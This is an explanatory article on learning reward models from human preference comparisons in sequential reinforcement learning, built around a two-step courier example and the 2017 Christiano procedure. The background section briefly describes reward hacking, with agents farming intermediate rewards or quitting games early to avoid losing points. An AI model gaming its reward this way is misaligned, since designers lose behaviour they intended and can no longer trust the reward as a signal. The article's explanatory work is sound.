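# Reward models trained from human preferences for sequential tasks, and what labellers must judge

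## Background: rewards, long-run value and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Traditionally, someone writes the rule for assigning rewards in advance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare samples of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one, and an algorithm fits a scoring function, called a reward model, to their choices.

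Rewards are learned from comparisons because scoring rules are hard to write. Designing one often takes a lot of prior knowledge about the task, as *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) notes. Nobody has a formula for good conduct by a household robot or by a car in a busy city, two examples from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). A formula that looks right can also lead to reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward through behaviour the designers would not want. Some agents have collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others have quit a game early to avoid losing points.

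Comparisons require less of people, who only need to recognise the better of two behaviours. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two research groups independently came up with the idea of learning from comparisons in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using short clips of video games and simulated robots.

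In a sequential task, each action changes the situation in which later actions take place, so an action can look good now and turn out badly later. A labeller, a person who compares or rates pieces of behaviour for use in training, may see the action but not its consequences, which makes good behaviour harder to recognise. Describing exactly what the labeller is missing requires a few terms.

### Rewards, returns and values

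The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. A state s describes the current situation fully enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next. In each state the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′, possibly with some randomness. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent chooses action a in state s. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … from one full attempt at the task. A clip, which most papers call a "segment", is a short stretch of a trajectory.

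The reward r(s, a) is a number for how good a single step is in itself, leaving aside what follows. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole trajectory of T steps:

G = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}

The same sum over a clip is the clip's partial return.

Many systems give distant rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2024) gives the example that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86. Later rewards count in full when γ = 1, but when γ = 0 the agent is myopic because they do not count at all. Myopic optimisation therefore means training each action only on the reward for that action.

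Value is the return to expect from a state onward under a given policy. A companion quantity, Q, fixes the next action as well:

V_π(s) = the expected return from s, following π

Q_π(s, a) = the expected return from s, taking a first and following π afterwards

The difference between the two is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is in the long run than the policy's usual choice:

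A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

Advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices. "Value" here means only a forecast of reward. Lambert complains in *The Nature of Preferences*, with some justification, that papers on human feedback also use the word for moral principles and do not always distinguish the two meanings.

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Its values, marked with a star, satisfy the Bellman optimality equations, which without discounting read:

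V∗(s) = the largest Q∗(s, a) over the available actions

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + the expected V∗(s′)

These equations reduce a long-run problem to a single step, provided the value of the next state is known. They also imply that an optimal advantage A∗ is never above zero, since no action can be better than the best one. The negative of the sum of the optimal advantages in a clip is the clip's regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones.

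### A courier with two decisions

A toy task illustrates the difference between reward and value. A courier robot starts the day by choosing "near" or "far". Choosing "near" gives a reward of 2 and ends the day. Choosing "far" gives a reward of −1 and takes the robot to a depot, where it chooses "deliver" for a reward of 10 or "go home" for a reward of 0. Both depot choices end the day. Rewards are not discounted, and all outcomes are deterministic.

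We solve the Bellman equations backwards from the end. At the depot, the best available return is the larger of 10 and 0, so V∗(depot) = 10. At the start, "near" gives a total return of 2, while "far" gives −1 plus the depot's value of 10, or 9, so V∗(start) = 9. The advantage of each action is its Q∗ minus the value of the state in which it is taken.

| State | Action | Reward | Q∗ | Advantage A∗ |
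|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | near | 2 | 2 | −7 |
| Start | far | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| Depot | deliver | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Depot | go home | 0 | 0 | −10 |

By reward, "near" beats "far" by 3. By advantage, "far" beats "near" by 7.

An action's advantage depends on how the courier behaves afterwards. The advantage column assumes that the courier behaves optimally at the depot, but a courier in training may not. If it delivers with probability p, the depot is worth 10p and "far" is worth 10p − 1, which exceeds the 2 from "near" only when p is above 0.3. "Near" is therefore the better choice for a courier that nearly always turns round at the depot and goes home. Someone who prefers "near" after watching that courier is right given its current behaviour, but would be wrong if it learned to deliver reliably. If the courier chooses by coin toss at both decisions, "far" is worth 4 and the start is worth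 3, so "far" has an advantage of +1 under that policy, compared with 0 under the optimal one.

Discounting would produce the same threshold. With a discount factor γ and a courier that always delivers, "far" is worth 10γ − 1 and is the better choice only when γ is above 0.3. The thresholds match because, as Murphy explains, discounting amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step.

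### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Now suppose that nobody has written down the rewards 2, −1, 10 and 0, and the designer has only labellers' choices between pieces of behaviour. To infer rewards from these choices, the designer needs a preference model, an assumed formula that links the two.

Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which long predates its use on robots. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, his own later review of the subject, lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main areas of application. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i above zero, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score x, which may be any number, positive or negative, turns this into a function of the difference in scores:

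P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_i − x_j)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95% and a lead of 7 gives 99.9%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

For behaviour, Christiano and colleagues let the items be clips and the scores be partial returns. Write r̂ for the reward model, usually a neural network, and Ĝ₁ and Ĝ₂ for the sums of r̂ over the steps of two clips. Then:

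P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(Ĝ₁) / (exp(Ĝ₁) + exp(Ĝ₂))

We can apply the formula to the courier, using the true rewards in place of r̂. If the clips are one step long, "near" earns 3 more than "far", and the formula predicts that labellers choose "near" 95% of the time. If the clips run to the end of the day, "near" totals 2 and "far, deliver" totals 9, and the formula predicts that labellers choose the day that begins with "far" 99.9% of the time. The labellers, the rewards and the formula are the same in both cases, so the change in clip length alone reverses which first move labellers are predicted to favour.

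Fitting means adjusting r̂ until its predictions agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred) ]

The labels μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the labeller chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if they chose clip 2, and a half each for a tie. Minimising the loss means choosing the r̂ that makes the observed labels most probable. Suppose the current r̂ gives "near" about a 95% chance of being chosen. If the labeller chooses "near", the pair adds 0.05 to the loss and training barely changes r̂. If the labeller chooses "far", the pair adds 3.05, and training pushes the total for "far" up and the total for "near" down. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on the subject, describes this as ordinary binary classification, with the preferred item as the class to predict.

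How often labellers disagree determines the sizes of the rewards. If 95 in 100 choose "near", the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 95/5, about 3. If all 100 agree, no finite gap is best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap then stops growing only if something constrains the network.

Comparisons also leave the reward function partly undetermined. Since only differences in return count, adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes no prediction about clips of equal length. This is harmless when every attempt has the same number of steps, but the courier can end its day after one step or two. If we subtract 8 from every reward, "near" returns −6 and "far, deliver" returns −9 + 2 = −7. The best policy switches to "near", even though the new rewards fit any set of one-step comparisons exactly as well as the old ones. *Models of human preference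 for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that variation in trajectory length is one of the conditions under which labels based on partial return can fail to determine a suitable reward function.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) includes a proof that the model maximises an explicit measure of simplicity under plausible constraints. That makes it a reasonable starting point, but the proof doesn't show that labellers behave as the model assumes. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The logistic curve can also be applied to different quantities. Partial return is the common choice, but Knox and colleagues use regret instead, which reflects a different guess about what people have in mind when they compare.

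A reward model must do more than fit the labels well. The generic procedure that Kaufmann and colleagues set out alternates between two phases. In the first, the system collects labels and refits r̂. In the second, it runs reinforcement learning with r̂ supplying the rewards, which produces new behaviour to label. The reward model thus learns to rank pieces of behaviour, while the agent uses it to decide what to do. They warn that this mismatch can itself lead to suboptimal policies.

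As Lambert notes, language models are usually given one reward for a complete response, so the sum in the formula has a single term. The courier's task is sequential, so its sum has more than one term.

### Where the foresight comes from

"Far" is better overall, even though "near" looks better at first. Recognising this requires connecting the −1 at the start with the 10 at the depot. That connection can come from the labeller, from the algorithm that adds up later rewards, or from exploration that reveals what follows.

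A labeller who knows about the depot can prefer the single step "far". If the labels reflect that knowledge, even myopic optimisation sends the courier the right way. But the labeller then has to forecast what the courier will do when it gets there, including whether it delivers more than three times in ten, and the designer has to know that the labels include this forecast. Earlier methods differed on what the labels mean. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER treats human feedback as samples of Q∗, and the later COACH treats it as samples of the advantage under the current policy. Approval of "far" over "near" makes sense as a statement about Q∗ (9 against 2) or optimal advantage (0 against −7), but is false as a statement about reward.

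Alternatively, the labeller can judge each step only for its own worth, and reinforcement learning can carry later rewards back to earlier choices. This is credit assignment, working out which steps of a trajectory made it good or bad. Value iteration, a standard method that Murphy describes, does this by applying the Bellman equations repeatedly. Every value starts at zero. The first pass sets the depot's value to 10 but still uses its old value of zero to compute the start, so "far" comes out at −1 and "near" scores higher. On the second pass, "far" is worth −1 + 10 = 9. Carrying the depot's value back one step took one extra pass, and longer tasks need more.

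Value iteration needs a complete map of states and rewards. Without one, the agent must explore, which means trying behaviour whose results it does not yet know. Commonly, the agent takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with some small probability, say 10%. With two actions, it then picks the less favoured one 5% of the time. Suppose the courier favours "near" at the start and "go home" at the depot. To make a delivery, it has to pick the less favoured action in both places on the same day, which happens on about one day in 400. Until then, the algorithm has no reward of 10 to add and the labeller has no clip of a delivery to judge.

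When one of these does less, the others must do more. If labellers judge only the current step, the courier needs an algorithm that adds up later rewards and enough exploration to reach a delivery. If it is instead trained myopically on those same labels, it stays nearby forever, however many deliveries it has tried, unless labellers take the depot into account before the courier reaches it. With less exploration, either the labeller or whoever draws the map must already know about deliveries the courier has never made.

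## Choosing what labellers compare: actions, states, clips or whole attempts

The designer's choice of what to show labellers determines how much of the future they have to imagine. Wirth and colleagues say a labeller can compare two actions in the same state, two states, or two trajectories. They consider action comparisons demanding for the labeller and trajectory comparisons "arguably the least demanding".

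### Two actions in one state

A labeller sees the courier at the start of its day and says whether "near" or "far" is better. This question has two readings. In the long-term reading, the better action is the one that leads to the better final result. The labeller then has to know where each action leads and how well the courier will choose later on, which is why the survey calls these comparisons demanding. One earlier method made them easier by rolling out a supplied policy before asking. The algorithm then only has to pick the preferred action in each state, here "far", and generalise to states that nobody labelled.

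In the short-term reading, labellers choose the action with the higher immediate reward, which takes no foresight. They prefer "near" (2) to "far" (−1), and at the depot they prefer "deliver" (10) to "go home" (0). But the algorithm can't find the best policy by combining these two answers, because they fit tasks with opposite best policies. If a delivery earned 2.5 instead of 10, labellers would give the same answers, but "far, deliver" would total 1.5 instead of 9, and the courier should choose "near" instead.

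Counting how often labellers disagree doesn't solve the problem, because we can infer only the gap between two rewards from those frequencies. Rewards of 10 and 0 at the depot have the same gap as rewards of 1 and −9, and with the second pair "far, deliver" totals 0. Comparisons within a state can't determine the unknown constant added to all of that state's rewards. Wirth and colleagues cite two earlier studies of people advising learning agents, and both found feedback about immediate reward difficult to use.

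Long-term action comparisons may also require fewer labels than trajectory comparisons. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proved upper bounds on how many labels suffice to learn a near-optimal policy. For trajectory comparisons, the bound can grow exponentially with the largest total reward a trajectory can earn, because when labellers nearly all prefer one trajectory, it is hard to tell from their answers how much better it is. For action comparisons, the bound grows exponentially with the largest optimal advantage (ignoring its sign), which is usually much smaller because an agent can recover from most single mistakes.

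The courier is an exception because going home from the depot is irreversible and loses 10, which is also the difference between its best and worst whole days. The theorem also assumes that labellers compare actions by their optimal advantages, so they must already know how the task should continue. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise bases its action comparisons on Q∗. These results show what labellers with that knowledge could achieve, but they don't establish whether people have it.

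### Two states

Now the labeller compares two states the courier might reach after its first move, one where it is at the depot and one where it has finished for the day after a small job. If the labeller judges each state by what the courier could still earn by acting well, the depot is worth 10 and the finished day 0. The labeller therefore prefers the depot, which means the courier should go "far".

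According to Wirth and colleagues, preferring one state to another means that some action in the first is better than every action in the second. State preferences therefore connect different parts of the task, which action preferences never do. The survey calls them slightly less demanding than action preferences because the labeller no longer has to compare actions, but the labeller still has to forecast what will follow from each state. The algorithm also needs information about which action leads to which state before it can use a ranking of states to choose actions.

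Chess suits this arrangement well because the rules determine the position that follows each move, and game databases already contain experts' assessments of positions, such as a slight or decisive advantage for White. The survey describes a chess program that learned from these assessments and approached the performance of a near-optimal handcrafted scoring function.

The survey's rule for such methods picks the action whose next state scores highest and ignores the reward for the step itself. In the courier example, it picks "far", whose next state scores 10, over "near", whose next state scores 0. It would still pick "far" if the step reward for "near" were 9.5, even though "near" would then be better by half a point. The omission is harmless in chess, where there is no reward until the game ends.

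Labellers can also compare states by looking only at the present. They will then probably prefer a finished job to an empty-handed stop at the depot, which favours "near". These short-term rankings don't determine whether one visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to the second best.

### Two whole attempts

A labeller who watches two complete days doesn't have to predict anything. "Far, deliver" returns 9, "near" returns 2 and "far, go home" returns −1, and the labeller can rank them in that order from what happened. People can also judge how a whole movement was made, such as whether a robot arm went straight to its goal or jerked along the way.

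The algorithm then has to infer which steps led to the labeller's preference. Suppose the only label ranks "near" above "far, go home". The mistake happened at the depot, but the label is equally consistent with "far" being a bad idea. Comparing "far, deliver" with "far, go home" would resolve the ambiguity, because the two days differ only in the second decision.

Labelling every action is laborious, so *RoDiF* (2026), a method for training robot policies, collects labels on whole trajectories and assumes that each step of the winner is probably better than the matching step of the loser. In the courier example, this assumption would turn the label above into "near beats far", which is correct if the courier always goes home from the depot but wrong if it could learn to deliver.

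Whole attempts have another advantage, which is easy to miss. Labellers might be judging return, or they might be judging regret, and for complete attempts from the same start the two give the same ranking. In a deterministic task without discounting, each step's regret is V∗(s) − r − V∗(s′). When we add these up, the values in the middle cancel:

regret of a whole attempt = V∗(start) − G

The courier's three possible days have regrets of 9 − 9 = 0, 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 − (−1) = 10, so a labeller who looks at results and one who counts mistakes will agree. On shorter clips they can disagree, because regret also depends on the value of the state where the clip stops. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated labels and compares whole trajectories, even though this makes credit assignment harder, because labels computed from the partial returns of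 segments match human judgements poorly.

The cancellation works only when both trajectories start in the same state. A day that begins at the depot and ends in a delivery has a return of 10, one more than the best day from the usual start, even though neither day contains a mistake. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states, and suggested advantages as a possible solution. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) defines comparisons only between trajectories that share an initial state. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), labellers compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles.

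Compared clips don't always have to start in the same state. The clips that Christiano and colleagues used generally began in different states, and their agents still learned. A reward model that adds up the rewards of each step can learn from such a comparison. If labellers prefer "deliver" alone to "far, deliver", that is evidence that "far" has a negative reward. This inference goes wrong if labellers make allowances for a hard start, because their judgements then no longer follow the sum of rewards.

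### Who works out which steps mattered

The survey also sorts the functions that a system can learn, and here the useful question is who does the credit assignment.

A value-based function scores a state by the long-run result expected from it. The chess program learned this kind of function from labellers who did the credit assignment before answering, by judging how a position would turn out.

A return-based function scores a whole trajectory from a short list of features, without anyone working out which steps deserve the credit. The system then searches for a policy that scores well. Wirth and colleagues describe a robot arm that learned to pass a bottle to a person who might be sitting, walking or running. People judged complete handovers, and the system learned to predict their verdicts directly from the numbers that set the arm's stiffness and path. This works when a few numbers can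 describe the behaviour. Wirth and colleagues put the usual limit for such direct searches at about a hundred policy parameters.

A reward-based function, such as Christiano and colleagues' reward model, scores single steps and leaves credit assignment to the algorithm.

The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose the depot's loading door jams, so that the courier can only go home from there. A value function learned earlier still scores the depot at 10, so a courier following it goes there and earns −1. The rewards for single steps haven't changed, so an algorithm that relearns where each action leads and plans with those rewards will choose "near". A return function can still rank the two days that remain possible, but its features may not fit a new round with three stops. Wirth and colleagues judge reward-based functions easy to transfer and value-based ones difficult,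 because values always depend on a particular optimal policy.

This advantage of reward-based functions depends on a stronger assumption about labellers. Their judgement of a step must depend only on the state and action given to the model, which is the Markov property applied to people. A labeller who saw the courier drop the parcel on the way will mark down the delivery. If the state description doesn't record the drop, the model is trained on a bad label for what looks like an ordinary delivery. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by scoring each moment from everything the robot has observed up to then. Return-based functions also avoid it, because they never split a labeller's judgement into steps.

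It is hard to tell which kind of comparison needs the fewest labels, because the reported counts mainly reflect how difficult the tasks were and how easy labels were to obtain. The chess program's best results took 2.12 million preferences, even with only 15 features. Typical methods needed 5 to 40 on toy control problems, and Christiano and colleagues needed several hundred on harder ones. The chess preferences came from existing databases, and most of the toy-problem preferences came from known returns, without a human labeller.

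### What whole attempts cost the labeller

The survey supports its ranking with an argument about foresight but does not measure labellers' effort. Later work on AI agents that carry out long computer tasks includes some measurements of that effort.

Long attempts take a long time to read. In *Counsel* (2026), reviewing a single attempt took about 20 minutes on one set of tasks and 30 on another. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025) needed 30 to 40 minutes, and close to two hours once verification was included. In both projects, people marked or checked errors, which is slower than choosing the better attempt, but a comparison requires reading two attempts.

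Clips take much less time to compare than whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than ten times the human time. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) repeats the older survey's three types and adds that clips reduce the expert's effort. But clips can be too short to judge, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports this problem with 50-step clips of simulated robots.

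People seem able to agree on the result of long attempts. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed in 89% to 99% of cases on whether an agent had fully completed its task. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators also agreed well when choosing the better of two whole attempts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the pairs of attempts matched a strong one with a lower-ranked one, and both projects gave annotators written criteria. Annotators would presumably disagree more if the attempts were closer in quality and they had no written criteria.

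Finding the decisive step is far harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), computer science students looked for the earliest decisive error in failed attempts averaging 156 steps. They had the full record, the outcome and machine-written summaries. Two annotators still named the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. This is a strong reason to leave credit assignment to an algorithm in long tasks. A labeller asked to judge a step by its eventual consequences faces a similar problem, but can't see the outcome.

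Some attempts are also hard to compare because each is better in a different way. If one robot sets the table faster and another handles the plates more carefully, an overall preference depends on which quality the labeller cares about. Torne and colleagues argue that clips make this worse, since two clips may come from different stages of the task. They show labellers full trajectories and ask for a separate preference on each quality, such as speed or carefulness. Across six manipulation tasks, their method beat sparse rewards and single overall preferences by 38 percentage points. The policy also trains on the separate scores, so the gain may not come entirely from asking labellers about each quality separately.

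Whole attempts are therefore the safest choice when they are short, start from similar situations and have a clear result. For longer tasks, the usual compromise is to compare clips, which keeps the labeller's job small but doesn't show what happens after each clip ends. The table lists what each option requires and which first move by the courier each question favours.

| Unit | Question put to the labeller | Foresight required | Work left to the algorithm | Courier's first move |
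|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, short-term | Which action is better in itself? | None | Weighing gains in one state against losses in another, which the labels don't determine | Near |
| Two actions, long-term | Which action leads to the better result in the end? | Consequences of both actions, including later choices | Generalising to unlabelled states | Far |
| Two states, short-term | Which situation is better now? | None | Deciding how often a good state must recur to outweigh a better one | Near |
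| Two states, long-term | Which situation offers the better future? | The likely result from each state | Knowing which action leads to which state | Far |
| Two clips | Which stretch went better, counting only what it shows? | None, if labellers keep to the question | Credit assignment within clips, and adding up rewards beyond them | Near for one-step clips, far for clips of a full day with a delivery |
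| Two whole attempts | Which attempt turned out better? | None | Credit assignment over the full attempt, or a search for policies that score well | Far if the courier delivers, near if it goes home |

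## Asking only what happens in a short clip: the standard procedure

Most systems that learn from comparisons of clips follow a procedure Christiano and colleagues set out in 2017. Labellers watch clips lasting one or two seconds and judge only what happens in them. The reinforcement learning algorithm must then learn which actions lead to good results later.

### Three processes running side by side

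Reinforcement learning, labelling and reward-model fitting all run at the same time. While people compare pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, the agent keeps training on the current reward model r̂ and switches to each refitted r̂ immediately.

Labels arrive throughout training, though more slowly as it goes on. On simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an agent that still acted at random. On Atari video games, the first 500 did, and r̂ trained only on the latest 3,000 labels so that comparisons of new behaviour had enough weight. (Collecting every label at the start worked badly.)

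The reward model predicts labellers' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues changed the fitting in several ways, including training an ensemble of three networks, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaging the results. They also used disagreement among the networks to choose which clips to show next. Choosing clips this way helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

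They also assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 0.9 × (the Bradley-Terry prediction) + 0.05

The predicted probability now stays between 5% and 95%, however large the gap between two clips' scores. Suppose r̂ correctly scores "far, deliver" 7 above "near", and a tired labeller clicks on "near". Under the plain formula, that click adds 7 to the loss, and training pushes hard to close the gap. With the allowance, it adds 3, and the push is about sixty times weaker. But gaps of 5 and 8 now predict almost the same split, about 95 to 5, so the size of a large gap is harder to infer from the labels.

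Finally, they shifted and rescaled the rewards from r̂ to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the agent used them. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so this step sets it.

### What the contractors had to judge

Most of the labellers were contractors who had never seen the algorithm. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The system discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

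Contractors were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they "actually witness". For Atari, they first played the game themselves for five minutes. When judging clips, they were to ignore how the agent had reached its situation, including whether it had more lives left or was on a later level. They were to count the agent dying during a clip as definitely bad, but to treat the clip as average play if the agent was already dead when it began.

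That last rule penalizes the death when it happens and not in the seconds afterwards, which is how a reward for single steps has to work.

With one-step clips of the courier, a contractor who follows the instructions is right to prefer "near" to "far", even if they know about the 10 waiting at the depot, because the instructions ask only about what happens in the clip.

For the robots, the instructions were almost a written scoring rule. A one-legged hopper should move right, with height as the tiebreaker. A robot arm should keep its tip near a target, and being near for a while and then far is worse than staying at a moderate distance. A sum of step rewards can express this preference if the penalty grows faster than the distance. With a squared penalty, distances of 0 and 2 give a total penalty of 4, while two steps at distance 1 give a total of 2.

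Contractors could only judge what was on the screen. The standard reward functions for these robots penalise large forces in the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video can't see the forces. A designer who cares about wear or battery use would have to display it in the clip or add a separate penalty for it to the reward.

This procedure assumes that people obey the instruction to ignore what happens after the clip, but Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

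### How reinforcement learning supplies the long run

Suppose labellers compare one-step clips drawn at random from the courier's days. Some pairs show two actions in the same place, but others compare "deliver" with "near" or "go home" with "far". These mixed pairs put all four rewards on one scale, which comparisons within a single state can't do. With enough labels, r̂ approaches 2, −1, 10 and 0, up to a constant.

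However, the agent is trained to maximise the discounted sum of r̂ over everything that follows each action, not to produce good clips. Once the courier has tried delivering, the later reward of 10 counts in favour of "far", so the courier learns to go to the depot even though every labeller preferred "near".

How far ahead this works depends on the discount factor, which was 0.99 for Atari and 0.995 for the robots. Atari clips covered 25 steps, and a reward 100 steps away, or four clip lengths, still counted for 37% of its full value. For the robots, whose clips covered 15 to 60 steps, a reward 200 steps away also counted for 37%.

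Summing rewards over such long stretches also sums the reward model's errors. If r̂ is 0.1 too high per step for some behaviour, the total error is 2.5 over a 25-step clip, but 10 over an indefinitely long run with a discount factor of 0.99. A reward model can therefore predict labels quite well and still mislead the agent.

### Results with people and with simulated labellers

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each already had a reward function, which the agent couldn't see but the researchers could use to score it. They compared human labels with labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

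On the robots, 700 labels were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 simulated labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that r̂ had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before high reward, which makes learning easier. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels were clearly better than simulated ones, apparently because contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

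The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They eventually came close on Seaquest and Qbert, but never did on SpaceInvaders or Breakout. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. Labelling errors, disagreements between contractors and an uneven rate of labelling may have made the human labels less effective. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human labels outperformed those trained on the true reward.

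On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of the game, in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, are confusing to judge. This didn't affect the simulated labels, which were computed directly from the score. A clip can therefore be too short for a person to judge even when a program can rank it correctly.

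These comparisons are less reliable than they look because each result with human labels comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robots.

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so labelling for each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing.

The more interesting tests involved behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and they knew exactly what behaviour they wanted.

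A backflip suits the procedure well because it fits largely within a clip of a second or two, and a person can see whether the robot is rotating. None of these experiments includes a task in which the right action looks bad for several minutes.

### How long a clip should be

On the robot tasks, labels on single frames worked much worse than the same number of labels on clips. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. A label on a long clip covers more steps, but the reward model then has to infer which of them mattered.

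Labelling time determined the compromise on clip length. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, labelling time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length at which this was so, and arrived at one to two seconds. The same rule would presumably give longer clips for a task that unfolds more slowly.

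They also tried replacing comparisons with the true total reward of each clip. The totals carry strictly more information, but on the robots they worked much worse than comparisons, probably because they varied so widely in size that they were hard to fit. On Atari, where the rewards were reduced to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

### The constant that equal-length clips leave open

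Comparisons of equally long clips leave open a constant c in the reward for every step, which matters for the courier because its days differ in length. "Near" takes one step and returns 2 + c. "Far, deliver" takes two steps and returns 9 + 2c. The short day wins when

2 + c > 9 + 2c, that is, when c < −7

A constant that is too high causes the opposite problem. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

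Christiano and colleagues removed all episodes of variable length. The robotics tasks normally end when the robot falls over, so they replaced that ending with a penalty for falling. On Atari, they hid the loss of a life and the end of the game from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous game. They said they made these changes because ending an episode when the robot falls reveals something about the task, and they wanted human labels to be the agent's only guidance.

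The same change would keep the constant c from affecting the courier's choice. If a short day continues with one idle step, "near, idle" returns 2 + 2c and "far, deliver" returns 9 + 2c, so c cancels when the two are compared. The reward model then has to learn what an idle step is worth, so labellers need to see some clips of a courier that has finished work.

Setting the mean reward to zero also fixes c, but not necessarily at the right value. Suppose the reward for "near" were 6 instead of 2. "Far, deliver" would still be the better day, with a total reward of 9 against 6. A courier that always goes far and delivers averages 4.5 per step. Subtracting 4.5 from every reward leaves 1.5 for "near" and 0 for "far, deliver", so the courier switches to the worse day. Switching would make sense if a courier that finished early could start another job at once, but not if it stopped.

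Another solution is to fix the reward after the end of an episode at zero and include some clips that run past the end. "Near" followed by nothing then totals 2 + c over two steps, compared with 9 + 2c for "far, deliver". The gap is 7 + c, so the labels contain information about c. Knox and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds and found that the partial-return model performed far worse without such clips, whether the labels were simulated or human. They call the fix imperfect because it assumes labellers value the time after the end at zero. A labeller who expects the robot to move on to another useful job may give that time some value.

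Comparing equal-length clips can also fail when the true reward is a fixed penalty per step. Every 50-step clip then has the same total, so a simulated labeller has no basis for preferring one to another. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues note this problem in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. A person would probably prefer the clip in which the agent gets closer to the goal, but would then be judging progress rather than partial return.

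### Getting more out of each label

Later researchers mostly kept the clips and the question and changed how the system learns from the answers. PEBBLE, a 2021 method that many later ones build on, reuses the agent's old experience for training and recomputes the rewards for all of it whenever r̂ changes. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for such methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that PEBBLE beat an updated version of the 2017 procedure on most of their tasks.

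Metcalf and colleagues taught the reward model how the environment works by training part of the network to predict the next state from the current state and action. This training needs no labels and can use every step the agent has taken. A simple final layer then learns the rewards from the comparisons. With 50 simulated labels on three walking and running tasks, one version reached 63% to 66% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 21% to 38% for PEBBLE.

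They describe this as matching what earlier methods achieve with 500 labels. That holds for one of the three tasks, but on the other two PEBBLE with 500 labels reached 74% and 86%. The same version collapsed on two tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, although a second version with a different training objective did not. Because the network is trained to predict only one step ahead, reinforcement learning still has to account for long-term consequences.

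In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, labellers also record their reasons for preferring a clip, and the reward model learns to predict those reasons as well as their choices. The reasons are meant to add information, since a choice between two clips doesn't determine the rewards of the individual steps.

### Coping with wrong labels

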